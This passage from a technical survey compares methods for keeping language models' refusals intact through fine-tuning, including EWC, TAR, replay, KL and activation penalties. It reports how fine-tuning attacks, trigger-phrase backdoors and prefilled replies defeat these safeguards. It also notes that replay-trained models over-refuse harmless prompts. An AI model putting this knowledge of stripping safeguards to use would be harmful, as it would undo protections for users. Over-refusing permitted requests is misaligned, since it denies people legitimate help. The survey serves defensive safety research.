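Here A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack A, and the average is over several kinds of attack. L_safe is low when the attacked model still behaves safely. L_keep is the loss on ordinary text plus a penalty that keeps the model's internal activations on that text close to what they were. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the two. TAR's loss measures how the model behaves after someone has trained it without any penalty, whereas EWC's penalty measures distance from an anchor while someone trains cooperatively.

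TAR also uses a local approximation. Computing exactly how the attacked weights depend on the starting weights would require differentiating through every step of the attack, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed displacement added to the starting weights. The choice of L_safe mattered a good deal. When they maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

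"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" limits its claims to attackers who only fine-tune and who have modest computing power, for example enough for 500 steps. An attacker with a good share of the original pretraining compute could train a model without safeguards anyway. The paper's method, TAR, protected refusals only slightly. Averaged over five attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

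TAR looked much better at withholding specialised knowledge. After attack, the defended model scored 35.2% on a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects tested.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran some of those tests. They distinguish whether an ordinary user will remove a safeguard by accident (the average case) from whether any attacker can remove it on purpose (the worst case). They ran three of TAR's own test attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The published results lay within the range they found, but for each attack, the attacker's best run brought the biology score above 60%. Another defence, RepNoise, also failed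 in some runs. Its original tests had no randomness, but at two of its three settings, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as a model with no defence.

An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so an average over runs is the wrong summary. If an attack worked on 30% of seeds, at least one of five independent runs would succeed 83% of the time. Averaging makes the same mistake as judging a penalty by random directions when training can find the worst one.

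Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The defended model's score on grade-school maths dropped from 74.4% to 4.8%, and many of its answers were nonsense. It also answered more harmful requests of other kinds, with the share rising from 4.3% to 18.8% on one of their two tests. They suggest the model may have forgotten its earlier refusal training while learning the new safeguard.

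According to Qi and colleagues, the original TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, tested against 28 attacks. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, tested against 26 attacks, and cites Qi and colleagues' evaluation. They recommend narrower claims like this, comparing them to the ratings of household safes, which certify resistance to an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes.

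In TamperBench, the broadest later evaluation, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to about 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, by no more than a tenth of its value. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and usefully the model complied. Every model's worst case was above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 relative to undefended Llama, but it had already reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Since the harm score partly measures the quality of the answers, some of the 0.12 may be due to the model being less capable rather than safer.

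A defense that helps against harmless fine-tuning may not help against malicious fine-tuning. CRL, another defended model in the same tests, had an average harm score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, against 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues also retrained several defences and tuned two of them against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Against that attack, one of the two, Booster, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the harm score was still 0.82 or higher for every configuration of both defences.

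## How weight penalties, output penalties and replay did in language model tests

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can keep a penalty in the loss throughout training, whatever the customer's data contain. Alssum and colleagues compared EWC with five other continual learning methods in that setting. EWC was arguably the worst of the six on two of the three tasks.

### EWC beside five other methods

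Alssum and colleagues first aligned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that sound harmful. They then fine-tuned the aligned model with LoRA (rank 8, three passes through the data) on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences or 10,000 Python problems. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model built to classify unsafe text, to judge the responses, and averaged each attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of harmful requests.

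The six methods keep different things from alignment:

- EWC keeps the aligned weights and their Fisher values.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps a copy of the aligned model. On the customer's own examples, it penalises squared changes in the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next word.
- A-GEM keeps some refusal examples. Whenever the customer's gradient would raise the loss on them, it removes the conflicting part of that gradient.
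- Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps refusal examples along with the logits, the raw scores that the aligned model gave each possible next word. It penalises squared changes in those scores.
- Refresh Learning mixes kept refusal examples into the training. Before each step it also moves the weights a little way up the new loss, furthest along weights with low Fisher values, to loosen what the model has memorised.
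- MagMax trains without a constraint and merges afterwards. For each weight it compares the total change since pretraining at the end of alignment and at the end of the customer's task, and keeps the larger.

| Method | Maths: ASR / score | Sentiment: ASR / score | Code: ASR / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
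| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

(All figures are percentages, and the customer's data were harmless.)

On maths, EWC lowered accuracy by one point, but ASR was still two thirds of what it was after plain fine-tuning. On code, EWC cut ASR by four fifths, but the model solved only 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning. EWC seems to do reasonably well on sentiment, but plain fine-tuning had done little damage there.

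If λ was the same for all three tasks, it was too small for maths and too large for code. That could happen if the importances were wrong relative to one another, which no choice of λ can fix. But the code run also had twice as many examples, so the penalty had longer to act. Alssum and colleagues don't report the value of λ, how they tuned it, or how they estimated the Fisher. Van de Ven found that the way the Fisher is estimated can shift the best λ by orders of magnitude. A better-tuned EWC might therefore have done better, but we can't tell by how much.

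LoRA adds another ambiguity, because it freezes the original weights and trains only the matrices A and B. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TamperBench, call EWC incompatible with LoRA for this reason in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. That claim seems too strong, since a trainer can compute the full change sBA and penalise each of its entries.

EWC can underpenalize weight changes if the trainer applies it to the entries of A and B themselves. Training usually starts with B at zero. While B is zero, no entry of A affects the output, so every entry of A gets a Fisher value of zero and can change without penalty. Suppose a single weight has Fisher value F and its change is the product ba, starting from b = 0 and a = 1. Changing the weight by 2 with b = 2 and a = 1 gives a penalty of 2λF. Making the same change with b = 0.1 and a = 20 gives a penalty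 of 0.005λF, which is 400 times smaller. Alssum and colleagues don't specify which weights their penalty covered.

The comparison with replay is also a little unfair to EWC. A-GEM, DER and Refresh Learning used 250 stored safety examples throughout training (500 for code), while EWC used the safety data only to compute its Fisher values. But LwF used no safety data during fine-tuning and still ended at 2.7% on maths, so the lack of stored examples cannot be the only reason EWC did worse there.

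### Harmful examples in the mix

Alssum and colleagues went on to test only LwF, A-GEM and DER on poisoned data, so their study doesn't show how EWC performs with harmful examples. They compared these three with existing defences, including Lisa. They tested the widest range of poison ratios in the maths runs.

| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
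| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

(ASR after fine-tuning on maths, with the total number of examples fixed at 5,000.)

At a 30% poison ratio, DER kept ASR below 5% with only 250 stored refusals against 1,500 harmful examples. At 10%, cutting the store to 50 examples raised ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%. At the highest poison ratio, DER's accuracy on maths was 20.6%, compared with 21.4% for plain fine-tuning.

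The one-weight model of a refusal suggests why so few examples are enough. At the starting margin of 6, EWC's penalty has a stiffness of only 0.00247. A penalty on the squared change in the margin, which is roughly what DER applies, has a stiffness of 2 however confident the model is. With 30% harmful examples and a penalty strength of 1, the margin settles at 5.85 under the squared-margin penalty, and the model still refuses 99.7% of the time. Under EWC, the margin settles near −2.6, and the model refuses 7% of the time. Both penalties are quadratic, but DER's is quadratic in the model's outputs, so it doesn't weaken when alignment has gone well.

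It is uncertain whether LwF's collapse came between 10% and 20% harmful data. Its ASR figures on the three tasks are 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% with both harmless data and 10% harmful data, and its accuracies on maths and sentiment are also the same in both settings. No other method's results repeat like this, so someone may have copied a row by mistake. If so, LwF may already have been failing at 10%.

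Alssum and colleagues attribute this to distillation becoming hard to optimise when the new data are very unlike what the original model learned from, which may be right. A simple balance between the new loss and the penalty doesn't predict a threshold, because LwF applies both to the same examples. Doubling the share of harmful examples doubles both the push towards answering and the pull back, so the weights settle at the same point. They get there faster, though, so a three-pass run might stop short of that point with 10% harmful examples and reach it with 20%.

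A-GEM did very well on harmless data but noticeably worse when 10% of the examples were harmful, with an attack success rate of 16.6% on maths, 15.0% on sentiment and 6.8% on code. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to contradictory objectives. A-GEM's correction also relies on the slope of the loss at the current weights, averaged over the stored examples, so a step can leave the average loss on those examples unchanged while weakening some refusals and strengthening others.

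Models trained with replay refused more harmless prompts than those trained with plain fine-tuning or LwF, which ASR doesn't measure. After poisoned fine-tuning, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones when the data was maths and 16.1% when it was code. The rates were 1.3% and 0.9% for plain fine-tuning, and 3.0% and 2.1% for LwF. Without a figure for the aligned model before fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether replay made the model more cautious or just preserved the caution it had. In tests on two other models, also with maths data, ASR after DER was 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% after plain fine-tuning.

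### A weight penalty on purely harmful data

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) came closest to an adversarial test of EWC in a language model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 500 harmful examples while penalising the distance of the weights from the aligned model, with the same stiffness for every weight. Their harmful score is the share of 1,000 unseen malicious requests that drew a reply a moderation model classed as harmful.

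The penalty kept the weights close to the anchor. Their distance from it was 0.90 at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 between those two steps. Ordinary training on harmless sentiment data moved the weights by more than 2.

So the model became much more harmful as the optimiser changed the direction of the displacement but kept its length. We would expect this from the resting-point formula for hostile data, which puts the displacement where it lowers the new loss most per unit of penalty. Early steps probably also included movement that did not lower the harmful loss, and the penalty gradually removed that movement.

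Lu and colleagues conclude that limiting how far the weights move can't preserve safety. Their experiment used one penalty strength, 0.01, so it shows only that a limit tight enough to prevent ordinary learning can still be too loose to protect refusals. A much larger value might have protected them, though any large λ also hinders new learning. They name EWC as a defence of this type but didn't test it.

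There may not yet be a direct test that fine-tunes an aligned model on purely harmful data with EWC or SI, at several values of λ, and compares the results with a run with no penalty. Indirect evidence makes it look unlikely that either method would keep the model aligned at any λ that still lets it learn. With EWC, ASR was 44.8% after fine-tuning on maths problems with no harmful examples, and adding harmful examples raised ASR for nearly every other method on that task. A penalty with equal stiffness for all weights failed on harmful data. On image classifiers, EWC and SI did worse on hostile data than unprotected training did on clean data.

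Still, this evidence is indirect. Fisher values carry some information that is lost by penalizing all weights equally, and freezing tests found that protecting well-chosen weights sometimes helped. A Fisher computed on borderline refusals, with the interactions between weights kept, could do considerably better than the penalty in *Safety Anchor*, though that would be surprising.

Lisa's measured safety can depend heavily on the test set-up. With maths data and 10% harmful examples, Alssum and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.8% for Lisa, while Lu and colleagues measured a harmful score of 40.4. Alssum and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for three passes over 5,000 examples, and Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes over 1,000. The two teams also used different judges and test requests. Lu and colleagues attribute the high harmful scores to prolonged fine-tuning.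 In their 50-pass runs, the existing defences they tried had harmful scores above 30 within ten passes.

Lu and colleagues also ran a test without any defence, to see how many different weight updates lead to harmful behaviour. They gave each layer a rank-1 LoRA update, ΔW = BAᵀ, and trained only B, keeping A as a fixed random vector. All eight random choices of A produced harmful scores above 65, and the cosine between any two of the resulting updates was below 0.01. They took this as proof that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space, too many for a defence to block one by one.

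The near-zero cosines follow from the choice of random A, as the paper's proof shows, and don't mean that the eight models learned different things. For an input x, each update adds B times the single number Aᵀx to the layer's output, so two updates with perpendicular A's can push that output in the same direction for the same request. Updates that look unrelated in weight space may therefore have nearly the same effect on what the model computes, which is an argument for penalizing changes in what it computes.

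### Penalising changes in the output

A common output penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. EWC is closely related to it. If p* stands for the aligned model's probabilities on the old prompts and p for the current model's, then for small displacements

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

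EWC with a full Fisher matrix is the quadratic approximation to a KL penalty on the old prompts. In the margin example, moving the margin from 6 to −6 gives a KL divergence of 5.97, close to the true rise of 6.0 in the old loss. The EWC penalty is only 0.18. A trainer who can run the aligned model during fine-tuning, or who has stored its outputs, doesn't need the approximation.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, tested such a penalty by fine-tuning two models of about 3 billion parameters for 20 passes over 300 examples, all harmful. They kept the weights on the new loss and the KL penalty fixed during training. With a weight of 0.9 on the new loss and 0.1 on the penalty, ASR ended above 89%. With 0.1 on the new loss and 0.9 on the penalty, ASR was 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, close to the 8.7% and 5.0% measured before fine-tuning.

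The margin model gives a simple rule for this. If α is the weight on the new loss and β the weight on the penalty, and both apply to the same harmful prompts, the two slopes cancel when

$$\text{chance of refusing} = 0.9975 \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

That is 10% for the weak penalty and 90% for the strong one, strikingly close to the measurements. Some of the agreement is probably luck. A model that always gives its likelier reply would refuse every time under the strong penalty, and the remaining few per cent would be requests that it answered before any fine-tuning. (The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. The rule uses the order that Goel and colleagues describe in their implementation, which is the reverse of the one in their main formula.)

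With the penalty on harmful prompts, then, even purely harmful data has a resting point that the provider can choose. The price falls on the customer's task if the penalty covers the harmless examples as well. Goel and colleagues therefore let the weights vary with an estimated risk s between 0 and 1 for each batch:

$$\beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \beta$$

One version takes s from a small classifier that looks at the model's internal activations before it starts to reply. Another uses a separate language model to judge the replies. Across five models of 3 to 8 billion weights, ASR after purely harmful fine-tuning was 1.7% to 9.1% with this method and 96% to 97% with plain fine-tuning. For the two models in the fixed-weight test, the adaptive results were 9.1% and 6.7%, about the same as with the strong fixed penalty. This is expected, because a good risk estimate stays high when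 all the data is harmful.

The adaptive version should be worth using on mixed data. With 1% to 9% harmful examples among general instructions, ASR for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.3% to 4.7%, against 86% to 91% for plain fine-tuning, and the model won about as many comparisons on ordinary instructions (71% to 79%, against 74% to 80% for plain fine-tuning). However, the comparison of task scores doesn't include the strong fixed KL penalty, so there is little support for the abstract's claim that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from penalties that don't adapt.

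The test prompts came from the same collection of 300 as the training examples, which favours a method that holds the model's outputs steady on those prompts. But the protection carried over to four other collections, where the average harmful score was 1.5% to 10.5%, compared with 31% to 85% for plain fine-tuning.

A penalty that depends on a risk estimate also loses one advantage of EWC, which works without anyone having to recognise bad examples. Goel and colleagues trained models on 100 examples of obedience with no openly harmful content, like those in the 2023 experiments. Plain fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's ASR from 3.4% to 22.8%, and the adaptive method still left it at 16.0%. The adaptive method did much better on Llama-3.1-8B, where ASR was 0.8%, compared with 19.7% after plain fine-tuning.

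Constrained fine-tuning, an earlier method used for comparison, applies a fixed penalty that restricts changes most tightly in the first few words of a reply, which largely determine whether the model refuses or answers. It does not estimate risk, and its ASR after purely harmful training was 4.3% to 14.0%. It was weaker when the attacker planted a trigger phrase by training the model to refuse harmful requests normally but answer them when the phrase was present. In four of the five models, ASR with the trigger was 21% to 46% under constrained fine-tuning, 4% to 18% under the adaptive method and over 90% under plain fine-tuning.

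### Which layer to hold

An output penalty can apply to the model's final probabilities or to the activations of an earlier layer, and the choice matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues penalised the change in activations across all layers while they trained on harmful data. The average change levelled off at about 35, below the level that harmless training produced, but the harmful score still rose from 12 at step 120 to 59 at step 480. The average size of the change was the wrong thing to limit, as was distance in weight space.

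Their own method penalises changes in one place only. Before fine-tuning, the provider records the final hidden state of the aligned model at the end of a few harmful prompts, the anchor prompts. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\theta^*}(x_k) \big\|^2$$

where x₁ to x_K are the anchor prompts and h is the final hidden state. The next-word scores are a fixed linear function of h, so this is close to DER, with the first word of the reply as the only thing it protects.

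Lu and colleagues then moved the penalty to other layers of the 32-layer model, with 10% harmful examples in the training data. The harmful score was 67.8 without a penalty, 76.8 with the penalty on layer 2, 55.9 with it on layer 30, and 5.8 with it on layer 32. When the penalty was on layer 30, only two layers came after it, but training those two was evidently enough to turn an unchanged intermediate state into a different reply.

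The same kind of bypass may have caused weight freezing to fail, and it is why GuardSpace applies its projector to every layer that LoRA trains.

The last-layer penalty kept harmful scores low across four tasks. With eight anchor prompts, λ = 50 and 10% harmful examples, the harmful score averaged 5.7, compared with 70.7 for plain fine-tuning and 52.5 for Lisa. The average task score was almost unchanged (78.2 against 78.1). At λ = 200, sentiment accuracy fell by less than two points. With 30% harmful examples, the harmful score was 7.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.3 for an older Gemma model.

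One anchor prompt did nearly as well as eight, lowering the score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues explain this by saying that the hidden states of malicious requests lie close together, so holding one in place would also hold its neighbours. In the aligned model, 100 unseen malicious requests lay at an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the anchor prompt, and 100 harmless ones at about 6.8. This supports the idea that many refusals share one mechanism, at least for direct requests in a similar style. But the harmless prompts were all film reviews, which are easy to tell apart from requests for help with crimes. A question about storing chemicals safely might lie much closer to the anchor prompt, and the tests didn't measure how often the protected model refuses such questions.

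A penalty on the start of the reply also leaves a gap when an attacker supplies the first few words of a compliant answer, because the reply is then already past the part that the penalty protects. This attack often defeated the repair by Bach and colleagues. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address attacks made when the model is in use, and their results all come from replies that the model started itself.

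### Fisher weights on activations

Hossain and colleagues, who consider EWC unsuitable for LoRA, applied its weighting to activations instead of model parameters. They worked with guard models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. Before fine-tuning, they ran 80 prompts through the guard model and picked 32 directions in activation space, including the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. The penalty grows as fine-tuning moves activations along those directions, and each direction has its own weight.

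They call the weights a diagonal approximation of Fisher information. What they compute for each direction is the average squared activation along it:

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(u_j^\top h(x))^2\big]$$

Fisher information would use the squared slope of the model's log-probability with respect to the activation, which can rank directions in the opposite order from the average squared activation. For example, if the activation along one direction is always around 10 but nothing later in the network uses it, its average square is 100 and its Fisher value is 0. If the activation along another direction is around 0.1 and the log-probability changes with a slope of 5, its average square is 0.01 and its Fisher value is 25. A penalty weighted by average squares would protect the first direction, even though it doesn't affect the output. So the results in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* provide little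 evidence about whether Fisher weighting helps.

The penalty strength also adapts, rising when the gradients of the task and the penalty conflict. Under the published update rule, it can change by at most 2.5% every 20 steps. The runs had about 190 optimiser steps, so the strength could hardly have moved more than a quarter from its starting value of 0.1, which makes it close to a fixed penalty in practice.

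Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and tested them on 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after plain fine-tuning, and to 75% with the penalty. WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%, and to 20% with the penalty. LlamaGuard-3's rose from 5% to 15%, and to 25% with the penalty. With only 20 prompts, each one changes the rate by five percentage points. The test also looked for refusal phrases, which makes little sense for a classifier that normally outputs a label. This is presumably why the original LlamaGuard-3 "refused" only one prompt.

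The Granite Guardian result is also odd because, after plain fine-tuning, the distance between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts was exactly 0.00, as were its other measures of structure. A model that responds identically to everything has probably broken altogether. In a larger and more informative test on WildGuard, the attack success rate over four benchmarks was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty left the guard model better than it started, perhaps partly because it kept feeding harmful prompts into the run and so acted as extra safety training. The fine-tuning data were all harmless, and Hossain and colleagues leave deliberately harmful data to later work.

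### Weights and activations together

If training can get round a constraint on weights and also one on activations, a provider might apply both. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that it must. (They are not the group that mapped safety basins in 2024.) For a layer with weights W and input h, followed by an elementwise function f, the change in output after fine-tuning is approximately

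$$\Delta y \approx f'(W h) \odot \big(W\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Constraining the weights makes ΔW small and leaves the term with Δh, the change in what the layer receives. Constraining the activations on a set of reference prompts makes Δh small there, but ΔW can still alter the output on other prompts.

The claim about activations is correct, and the problem is the same as when the sample used to estimate the Fisher lacks a kind of request. The claim about weights needs a qualification, because Δh is zero on any prompt for which the constraint fixes every layer's output, as in GuardSpace. A weight constraint allows a nonzero Δh when it covers only some of the weights or holds only approximately.

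Peng and colleagues build the same kind of projector as GuardSpace, but apply it to the gradient of only one weight matrix in each layer, the output projection of the feed-forward part. They describe no such projection for the attention weights, so changes to those weights could still alter the activations. With plain gradient descent, projecting the gradient keeps the update within the allowed directions. But Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which would push the update partly out of those directions unless the trainer projects again afterwards.

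An activation penalty covers some of the remainder. Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on about 100 million tokens of text, about 70% of which are harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. During fine-tuning, they feed harmful prompts through the current model and penalise squared changes in the features that they link to refusal. Penalising only these features, rather than the whole activation, should leave more freedom for the customer's task.

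They tested the combination on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights, with several customer tasks and shares of harmful data. They report the lowest harmful scores of any method they compared, with little loss of task accuracy. The method also includes harmful prompts in every training batch, as DER does, so replay may explain part of the improvement.
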